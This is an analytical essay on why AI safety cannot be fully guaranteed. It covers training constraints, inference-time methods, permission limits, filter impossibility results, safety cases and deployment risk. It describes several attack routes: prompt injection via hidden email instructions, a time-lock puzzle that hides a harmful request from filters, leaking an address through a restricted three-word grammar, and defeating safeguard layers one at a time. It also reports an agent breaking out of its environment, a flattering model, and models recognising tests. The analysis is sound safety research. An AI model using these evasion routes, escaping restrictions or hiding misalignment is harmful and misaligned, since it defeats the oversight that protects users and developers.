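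An average is a poor measure of how often harm occurs. If 60% of a model's answers score −2 and 40% score +1, the average is −0.8 and the model meets a limit of zero, even though the cost model classifies 40% of its answers as harmful. A model also meets the limit if 99% of its answers score −1 and the rest score 50. Safe RLHF pushes the model towards the limit but includes no proof that the finished model meets it.

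### Adding a test with a chosen confidence

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, supply such a proof by adding a final test:

1. Developers choose a limit on the average cost and an acceptable chance of error, such as 10%. They set aside some of their prompts for the test.
2. They train a candidate model on the other prompts under a deliberately stricter limit. The average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation has to stay below the chosen limit, which makes the candidate more likely to pass.
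3. The candidate answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. Software calculates an upper limit for the true average cost: the sample average plus t × s/√m. Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is about 1.28 for a 10% chance of error and a large m.
5. If this upper limit is no higher than the chosen limit, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep their earlier model.

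Suppose the chosen limit is 0, the sample average is −0.5 and s is 10. With 4,000 test answers, the upper limit is about −0.30, so the candidate passes. With 400 answers, the upper limit is about +0.14, and the same candidate fails because the smaller test leaves too much doubt.

The theorem guarantees that the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee covers the average cost, not the share of harmful answers. In the experiments, the cost model still classed roughly 1% to 3% of the trained models' answers as harmful.

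In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the limit. This puts the failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, which only just confirms the theorem. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 down to −12 on a larger model. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran each method only once per limit.

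The calculation assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for large samples, but it fails if rare answers have enormous costs. Suppose one answer in a million has a cost of 2 million and every other answer has a cost of −1. The true average is about +1, which exceeds a limit of 0. But in about 99.6% of tests with 4,000 answers, every answer would have a cost of −1 and the model would pass. An alternative calculation in the same work uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires known minimum and maximum costs instead of a normal distribution and usually gives a looser bound.

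Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If developers train 20 unsafe candidates and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. The guarantee no longer applies when the prompts change. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or users may reword them to avoid detection.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

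A good average can hide a few terrible answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the trained model's whole cost distribution with the reference model's. If each model's answers are sorted from lowest to highest cost, and the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any rank, the relationship is called first-order stochastic dominance. The trained model then exceeds any given cost no more often than the reference model does.

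Exact dominance is hard to train for, so the method uses a looser condition. It measures how much lower the trained model's cost is at each rank, counts ranks where the cost is higher as zero, and requires the average to reach a chosen amount, which was 10 in the experiments. A model can meet this condition while its worst answers get worse. If the cost is 20 lower at 99% of the ranks and 500 higher at the top 1%, the average is 19.8 and the model passes.

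The proven improvement is the chosen amount minus whatever the model loses at the ranks where it got worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that these losses typically approach zero as training continues, but do not prove this. Developers can also give more weight to the ranks with the most harmful responses. In the example, the model would fail if only the most harmful 1% of responses counted.

Results with a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. The cost model classed 55% of the reference model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and between 88% and 97% for seven versions of the new method. The version that reached 97% counted only the answers with the highest cost scores, but its average cost score was higher than Safe RLHF's and its answers were less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests absent from training, another model judged that version less harmful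 than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. Even perfect dominance would prove only that the model is no worse than the reference model, 45% of whose answers were classed as unsafe.

These three training methods define harm by the score of a learned cost model, which can have the same blind spots as a reward model. They also rely on sampled prompts, so none of them limits the cost score of an answer to a prompt chosen by an attacker.

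### "Almost surely" safe answers

Other methods leave the model unchanged and control how the software generates answers from it. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) claims safety "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one.

InferenceGuard gives each answer a safety budget. A cost model deducts from the budget as the answer grows, and an answer that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty. If such an answer had even a one in a trillion chance of appearing, the average penalty would be infinite. If an optimal way of generating answers has a finite average penalty, it must therefore give such answers zero probability.

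This proof is sound but applies to an ideal procedure. Real software replaces the infinite penalty with a large number, and a penalty of 1,000 on a one-in-a-million event adds only 0.001 to the average. The software also samples a limited number of continuations and keeps the best ones, so it may not find a safe answer even if one exists. One version uses a small trained network to predict which unfinished answers will stay within budget, and that network can be wrong.

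In tests, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Alpaca's 9% failure rate shows how far the software can fall short of the theorem. If the researchers used all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, Beaver's result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.09% on similar prompts. Ji and colleagues leave open whether the theorem still holds when users try to jailbreak the model.

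Safe RLHF's limit on average cost can also be applied when a model generates answers, instead of during training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small set of prompts to work out how heavily to penalise cost, then score candidate answers by reward minus that penalty. For methods that score complete answers, the link to an average-cost limit is exact in theory. For methods that steer each token, the researchers call it a heuristic. They also warn that the penalty may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the ones used to set it.

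### Constrained decoding

Guarantees are much stronger for the form of an answer than for its meaning. In constrained decoding, developers write a grammar for acceptable outputs. Before the model samples each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. Ramnauth and colleagues cite Outlines, a software library that turns such rules into a decoding procedure and guarantees that the output follows them.

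Suppose the shop's assistant can answer only "shipped", "delayed" or "delivered". Then no prompt can make it write an address, whatever the temperature or fine-tuning. This is a worst-case guarantee that fails only if the software has a bug or someone turns the constraint off. But the assistant can still say "delivered" about a lost parcel, and if the grammar includes a free-text comment field, it can write an address there.

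Even the three-word version can leak a customer's address over several answers. An attacker might persuade the model to say "shipped" if the street name begins with A to H, "delayed" for I to P and "delivered" for the rest. Thirteen answers of this kind can distinguish about 1.6 million addresses. The guarantee still holds as written, because no single answer contains an address. To prevent the leak, the developer would have to stop the model from reading addresses or limit how many questions a person can ask.

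Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which methods that cover more of a model's behaviour enforce it less strictly. RLHF influences almost everything a model writes but guarantees none of it, while a grammar fully controls one narrow property of the output.

### Permission limits

An agent can do harm only through its tools. Suppose the shop gives its assistant one tool that looks up orders and another that drafts emails for staff to approve. The model produces only text, and a separate program reads it and runs a tool when it finds a valid request for one.

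If a customer's message tricks the model into requesting a €5,000 payment to a thief, the program returns an error because it has no payment tool. The program also has no password or key for the shop's bank account, so it could not make a valid payment even if a bug let the request through.

This argument holds however likely the model is to request a payment. It covers every prompt, every random draw and every version of the model, including one fine-tuned to steal. It rules out only payments from the shop's account through this program. The model can still falsely tell a customer that it has sent a refund, or draft an email that persuades an accountant to pay the thief.

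The guarantee ends if someone adds a payment tool, or a broader tool that can make payments, such as a web browser logged in to the bank. It also ends if the agent can break out of its restricted environment, as OpenAI's long-running internal model did. If the agent needs to make payments, the bank can enforce a limit of €50 a day, so the agent can lose at most that amount each day, whatever the model outputs.

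CaMeL, a design published in 2025, applies more detailed limits to agents that read untrusted text. It addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in an email or web page. Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's agent to read a customer's message about order 1182 and confirm the new delivery date by email:

1. One model sees only the staff member's request. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the date and emails the customer.
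2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It passes the message to a second model that has no tools and can only return the date.
3. The message contains a hidden instruction to send the customer file to a thief. It may fool the second model into returning a wrong date, but it cannot add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks the shop's policy, which might require that the recipient's address come from the order record and not from the message.

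A cruder permission would only allow or forbid all email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the design in companies, notes that if email were allowed, an injected prompt could still make the AI send sensitive data in a plausible email. CaMeL checks each tool call against the data's origin and the context, without having to recognise the attack.

The protection depends on the quality of the policy and the interpreter. If the policy lets the agent email any supplier, a confidential price list can go to the wrong one. The design also does not protect against harmful requests from staff. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. Some of Python's features make it hard to analyse a program before running it, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow.

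### What filters cannot guarantee

Permission limits do not help when the harm lies in the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers often add filters meant to recognise harmful prompts or answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can defeat every efficient filter of this kind.

The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which locks a message so that opening it takes a long series of calculations that nobody can shorten. Software that writes ordinary prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker replaces those numbers with a locked harmful request, which looks equally random. The specially built model recovers the numbers from the finished prompt, unlocks the request and carries it out. A filter that must run much faster than the model cannot unlock the request in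 time, so it cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one.

The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter must let most innocent prompts through. This version of the proof doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but developers would then have to make sure the filter itself is safe. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even filters that take much longer to run fail.

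A second theorem covers filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models may behave in a contrived way, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe goes further than their theorems. The theorems show that filters cannot work for every possible model, but not how well they work for a particular one. The theorems also do not apply to the missing payment tool, since a locked message that gets past a filter still cannot give the agent access to a bank account.

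### Proving that a whole system is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply it to the effects of AI on the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
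- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Its world model relates genetic sequences to disease, and its specification limits the risk that a sequence could help make a pathogen. An AI system would prove that each sequence's risk stays below the limit, and the developers would not need to understand how the AI works. But if the world model wrongly listed a dangerous sequence as harmless, the proof would still be valid and the machine would still make the sequence.

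A safety proof becomes less reliable as it covers more steps, because the world model could be wrong at each one. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the chance of error is at most 0.1% per step. A proof of safety over 100 steps then supports at least 90% confidence that the system will be safe in the real world. Over 1,000 steps, the figure falls to 37%.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions from a world model are not enough for safety, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that software can analyse formally. It cites work in which researchers measured the error of such models, but a combined system is still a goal.

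### Can anyone specify harm?

The specification is even harder to get right for a chatbot. Whether advice to stop taking a medicine is harmful depends on the person's illness, their other treatments and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and consider requiring that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would have to read the AI's beliefs reliably. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once an AI optimises against it, as happens with reward models. If the specification uses a neural network to recognise harm, the proof again depends on a learned model.

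Drechsler and Plump's reasoning program can reject an action labelled as manipulative, but another component has to decide whether to apply that label in a real conversation. If that component labels emotional pressure as honest advice, the program's decision can be formally correct but still wrong.

Critics also doubt that adequate world models are possible. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could not get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares some proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

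Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about complexity in three ways. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating safety. Second, an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

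The second reply is the weakest. A trustworthy proof needs a model that people can check, but a dangerous AI might predict the world well using internal calculations that nobody can read. The third reply is right about transparency but does not make the assumptions easier to establish.

On specification, Dalrymple's group reply that a whole system may be easier to specify than one of its parts. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a car not hit one. AI can also help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. In the meantime, the group recommend starting with narrow problems, such as building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They and their critics agree that such projects are useful, but disagree about whether the method can extend to an assistant that talks to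 anyone about anything.

### How far AI-written proofs help

Progress in 2026 helps most with the verifier. Dalrymple's group wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees of even fairly simple software properties required highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI would do much of that work. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

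AI systems can now write very difficult proofs. OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Its models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. Similar tools could make it much easier to verify the program that runs an agent's tools, or an interpreter like CaMeL's.

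Provers cannot prove a false statement, however. "This chatbot never gives a harmful answer to any prompt" is false for an ordinary chatbot that samples from its full distribution, since every answer has some positive probability. A prover could work on a weaker statement, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer over a defined set of prompts. But someone would first have to define "harmful", whereas a mathematical conjecture is already stated exactly.

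### Absolute wording and absolute enforcement

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A rule such as "never help anyone build a biological weapon" is absolute in its wording. But Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so its rules change the probabilities of Claude's answers and don't guarantee compliance. A firm rule can still be better than a flexible one because it gives testers a clear standard for failure and leaves a persuasive user no exception to argue for.

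With the missing payment tool, by contrast, the shop doesn't need to tell the model never to make payments, because the software gives it no way to make them. Drechsler and Plump's program falls between the two. If an acceptable alternative exists, the program rejects any action that someone has labelled as breaking a strict rule. If there is none, it reports the problem. It applies the rule the same way every time, but the labels can be wrong.

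Developers can enforce a rule in this way only if ordinary software can detect violations. A bank's software can enforce a spending limit of €50 a day by adding up the payments. But software can't detect every violation of "Never help anyone build a biological weapon", because help can be worded in countless ways. It can still enforce part of that rule at a later stage, by blocking a DNA synthesiser from making any sequence on a list of known pathogens, whatever a chatbot has told the customer.

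## What the lack of a guarantee means for deployment decisions

If software cannot detect every violation of a rule, a developer who releases a model accepts that some will occur. The acceptable number depends on how bad each violation is, how often people use the model in situations where one could occur, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Setting a tolerable failure rate

A developer can calculate the highest acceptable failure rate by dividing the number of incidents they would accept in a year by the number of occasions that year when one could occur.

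If a service gives a billion answers a day and its developer can tolerate 10,000 rude ones, the acceptable rate is 1 in 100,000. Rude replies annoy people and drive away a few customers, but the developer also learns from the complaints what to fix.

Help with mass-casualty weapons needs a different calculation, because very few people ask for it. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get such help, and that one in a hundred of those who succeed goes on to carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. The developer accepts at most a one in a thousand chance of causing such an attack each year. If p is the chance that a given person gets the help, then

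1,000 × p × 0.01 = 0.001

so p can be at most 1 in 10,000. But a determined person will not ask only once. If each of them makes 100 independent attempts, the limit for a single attempt is about one in a million.

At that limit, the service helps one such person every ten years, or in one answer in 3.65 trillion. This is over 36 million times stricter than the limit for rudeness. By the 3/n rule, confirming it from ordinary traffic would take about 30 years without a case. Testers could feasibly check the per-attempt limit with about three million simulated attacks, but the result would apply to real attackers only if the testers thought of the same tricks.

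These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real values well. If 10,000 people a year try instead of 1,000, the limit becomes ten times stricter. The one-in-a-thousand annual risk is also debatable, because if the attack would kill 10,000 people, that risk amounts to an average of ten deaths a year from one service.

When harm is reversible, a developer can release a model with a rough estimate of its failure rate and correct the model later, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The harm stops growing once someone fixes the fault. A fault that causes 10,000 rude replies a day and takes five days to find and fix causes 50,000 in total. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, the estimate has to be right before release. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of irreversible harm grows to 9.5% over a century, and a 1% yearly chance grows to 63%.

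### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation regulators accept a failure rate above zero even for faults that would bring down an airliner. Their usual target is at most about one such failure in a billion flight hours.

Testing alone cannot confirm that a system meets this target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical methods would need an excessive amount of testing. By the 3/n rule, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years to complete the required three billion flight hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and found that these did not remove the need for so much testing.

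*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. To get the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the system must already have run for about a billion hours without failing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

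Manufacturers therefore rely on more than tests of the finished aircraft. They measure how often physical parts fail and calculate what combinations of failures would do. For software, they try to prevent design errors through strict development rules, reviews and tests of each written requirement, instead of measuring a failure rate of one in a billion before the aircraft flies.

The comparison with aviation is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. Developers of language models can't measure such low rates either, and they lack most of the other evidence that aviation engineers have. For example, they can't trace a model's parameters to requirements, as engineers can with lines of flight software, because nobody wrote the parameters to meet a requirement.

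Driving is a better example of a field where people can establish safety by counting. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This works because injury crashes are common enough to count, the miles come from the streets where the cars operate, and human drivers provide a baseline for comparison.

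The same record can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 270 million miles, the upper limit on its estimated death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate.

### Where these comparisons fail

The junctions a Waymo car meets next month will mostly resemble last month's, and no one designs them to make it crash. But some chatbot users search for inputs that make the chatbot fail, so 270 million harmless conversations are weak evidence about the next jailbreak. Aviation also has adversaries, but its one-in-a-billion target covers faults in the aircraft, while airports separately screen passengers to prevent hijackings.

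Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that attackers face uncertainty too. They treat an answer as a series of guesses about which tokens belong in the safest possible reply. Littlestone's dimension is the lowest limit on mistakes that any guesser can guarantee. Under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, no fast algorithm can approximate this number for every set of safe replies. This prevents developers from using it to predict how often a model will go wrong, and attackers from using it to plan a reliable attack.

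This probably isn't very reassuring. The result concerns the hardest cases and may not describe any particular model. More importantly, an attacker who can try another prompt with almost no effort doesn't need to predict which one will work. They can find by trial and error the failures that the developer has to know about in advance.

Copies of one model also share the same faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI assistant that has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the models are unrelated, about ten hospitals have a faulty assistant, and the chance that all 1,000 do is 10^(−2000). If the hospitals all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of hospitals affected is ten in both cases, but a country that can cope with ten hospitals losing their records on one day may be unable to cope with a thousand.

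Waymo's fleet shows the same problem on a small scale. Fortune reports that in November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, that is no reason to take other drivers off the road, but cars that run the same software may all misread it. Shared software also has the advantage that one correction can fix every car.

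### What a second safeguard adds

Developers of hosted models usually combine refusal training with filters and monitoring. The benefit depends on how often the safeguards fail together:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose each of two safeguards misses 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% × 1% of attacks, or one in 10,000, get through both. If the second still misses 1% of all attacks but misses half of those that get past the first, 1% × 50%, or one in 200, get through both, which is 50 times as many.

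A trick that disguises a request from the model may well disguise it from the filter too, especially if the filter is a similar model. Even when safeguards are independent, attackers can make them less useful by defeating them one at a time. If each layer lets through about one attempt in 100, an attacker who can see which layer blocked a request needs about 200 attempts to beat the two separately, instead of 10,000 to beat both at once. This works only if the trick that beats one layer doesn't interfere with the trick that beats the other.

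Testers can detect strong dependence at these rates. In 10,000 attacks, they would expect one double failure if the safeguards were independent and 50 in the other case. They can't detect it at much lower rates. If each safeguard misses one attack in 100,000, independence implies one double failure in ten billion attacks, and checking that would take about 30 billion. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to an old software engineering idea, having separate teams write versions of a program so that one can cover for another. The idea assumes that the versions fail independently, which experiments can't justify when the required reliability is extremely high.

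A single software flag can disable two safeguards at once, as a case at Anthropic shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there during that time. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have let someone review the exchanges afterwards.

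Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent in that period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, though a request disguised well enough to get past one Claude model might also get past another. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist. Multiplying the miss rates of the filter and the log would have left the flag out of the estimate.

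### Is a low failure rate enough?

One view is that making failures unlikely rather than impossible is ordinary engineering. Every useful machine sometimes fails, and people accept this when the benefits are large enough. Engineers learn from the failures, as when a bridge collapse leads to better bridges. On this view, asking for proof that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer sets a standard that no car, medicine or bridge meets.

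The best reply is that the standard is acceptable, but AI developers probably don't meet it. Engineers understand well why bridges stand up, and a collapse is bad but survivable. The comparison holds for rude replies and most wrong answers, because developers can learn from those mistakes. For rare and severe harms, however, developers neither understand the mechanism well nor have a long series of survivable failures to learn from.

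Others hold that a low failure rate is unacceptable when one failure is irreversible. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) take this position in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Such an AI would substantially surpass people in all fields, including science and war. They argue that if it had the wrong goals, nobody would be left to correct the next version, so they call for aggressive government action to prevent this.

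A critic can answer that no policy brings the risk to zero. A government ban on AI development may fail, and it may also delay medicines. Forbidding everything with a non-zero chance of catastrophe would forbid nearly everything, so people have to compare probabilities. MIRI's researchers believe that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, so their case does not depend on a tiny chance. The dispute is mainly over how large the probability is, and test results from current chatbots do little to settle it.

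Smith (2026) argues in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera* that no one can guarantee a person will never cross a red line, and that the same is true of neural networks, for the same reasons. Hospitals still hire pharmacists without proof that they will never poison a patient.

Hospitals also lock up dangerous drugs, keep records and may require two signatures. A pharmacist who breaks the rules can go to prison. People can send a chatbot the same request 10,000 times, with the chatbot having no memory of earlier attempts, but a criminal can't do this with a pharmacist. Smith's comparison is therefore a good argument against demanding perfection, but it gives little support for relying on character alone. Developers can copy some of the hospital's controls, such as permission limits and logs. However, a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second signature because it has the same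 faults as the first.

The fourth position distinguishes accidental harm from deliberate attacks. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, credit RLHF with making chatbots fit for the general public. Earlier models repeated offensive stereotypes without being tricked into it. The prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to make GPT-3 do so. After RLHF, users mostly got such text only when they tried to.

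Narayanan and colleagues consider reinforcement learning from human feedback pointless against people who can write code or have even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a fraudster can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open one. The researchers conclude that defenders should protect whatever the attackers would target, such as social networks or software with security holes. Ordinary users who occasionally misbehave are different because they use finished products. The company can fix the temperature, scan for known attack strings and suspend accounts, and none of these defences has to be perfect.

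The strongest reply to the essay, which was written when Google still called its chatbot Bard, comes from later evidence. Attackers who need the most capable model may have to use a hosted one, and two of the hosted models in FAR.AI's July 2026 test resisted all 1,500 attacks. Some of that resistance probably came from filters, which the essay's definition of alignment excludes. The protection may also last only until an open model catches up, which currently takes several months. That delay can still be useful if defenders use the time to repair their software or prepare for an attack.

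The claim about accidents now seems to overstate how well RLHF prevents them. OpenAI's flattering model and ChatGPT's weaker safeguards in long conversations harmed or endangered people who were not attacking the systems. Narayanan and colleagues foresaw part of this, writing that alignment would matter more as AI systems gained autonomy and that a purely technical approach would probably not prevent accidents with agents. They also doubted that training should be the main defence against prompt injection for a model with access to private email.

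### Safety cases and outside reviews

In industries such as nuclear power and railways, operators often have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case does not have to include a proof. Its advantage over a list of test results is that reviewers can see which claims support the conclusion and challenge the weakest ones.

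Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this form. Its section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that people did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, including that harm from known misalignment is low and that severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

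The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If Anthropic would have noticed serious misalignment, not having noticed any is good evidence that there is none. Suppose there was a 10% chance of hidden misalignment before testing. A clean result lowers that chance to 1.1% if the tests would catch the misalignment 90% of the time, but only to 7.2% if they would catch it 30% of the time.

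Outside reviewers have concentrated on this weakness. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the company's models as very low but "not fully negligible". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI abilities, agreed in March with Anthropic's similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. But it suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident in the verdict because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is statistical evidence that became available only after release.

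In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. The Next Web reports that the company did so because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A Claude model that reviewed the draft with access to internal messages wrote that senior staff had argued both ways.

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards or on alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.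 Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A safety argument that relies on models' limited ability becomes weaker as models become more capable. If training and safeguards can't become the main reason for confidence, the same safety case will eventually fail even if the models behave no worse. METR saw signs of this in another part of the report, on AI that speeds up AI research. It had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the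 mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A safety case constrains a developer only if a weak one has consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute about this between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show the risk was low enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be reasonable when rivals would carry on regardless, but it means a failed safety case no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop.

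### How the EU code treats acceptable risk

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, whose risks could affect society as a whole. Developers who sign it commit to stating in advance how they will decide whether each such risk is acceptable, and to using that decision when they choose whether to develop, sell or use the model. They have to leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for people who get round the safeguards, but they don't have to prove that a harmful outcome is impossible.

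The developer chooses the acceptable level of risk. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the thresholds must be measurable and based on what the model can do. Because developers set the thresholds beforehand, they can't relax them just to release a particular model. This constrains a company under commercial pressure, but it doesn't ensure that the thresholds are strict enough, and two companies can accept very different risks to the same public.

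Developers can also revise thresholds between releases. Anthropic did this in its own policy during 2026, independently of the EU code. According to The Next Web, its threshold for chemical and biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts in its report that its models may significantly help attackers, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be justified, since a search engine can also help an attacker, but anyone comparing two of the company's reports has to check whether the risk has changed or only the definition.

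### Hosted models and released weights

A developer who hosts a model can keep correcting it after release. If users find a jailbreak that produces 20 seriously harmful answers a day and the developer blocks it after ten days, the total is 200. If people have downloaded the weights and keep using the jailbreak at that rate for three years, the total is about 21,900. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the harmful answers will keep the old one.

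Hosting helps only once someone notices the problem. The Next Web describes a second incident on Anthropic's contractor platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which ran without filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but Mythos Preview had already been exposed for about two weeks. Retraining can also fail to fix a fault or cause a new one, because it changes behaviour no more reliably than the original training did.

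Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to consider what a malicious person could do with the model after fine-tuning away its refusals, which takes only modest skill. The harm probability measured for the original model is the wrong basis for this decision because it doesn't account for such changes. Release may be fine even with poor safety training if the modified model would only help someone write ruder insults. But if it would help them build a weapon that they could not otherwise build, no amount of RLHF makes release safe, and the developer would have to remove the model's ability to provide that help.

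Only the harm that an open-weight release adds should count against it. Narayanan and colleagues argue that existing open models are already good enough for disinformation and scams, so one more model of the same quality would change little for those uses. Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. For example, outside researchers used them for most of the experiments that revealed how fine-tuning weakens refusals. But if a release does add a dangerous ability, the company can't undo it. A company that is unsure can host the model first, watch how people use it and publish the weights later.
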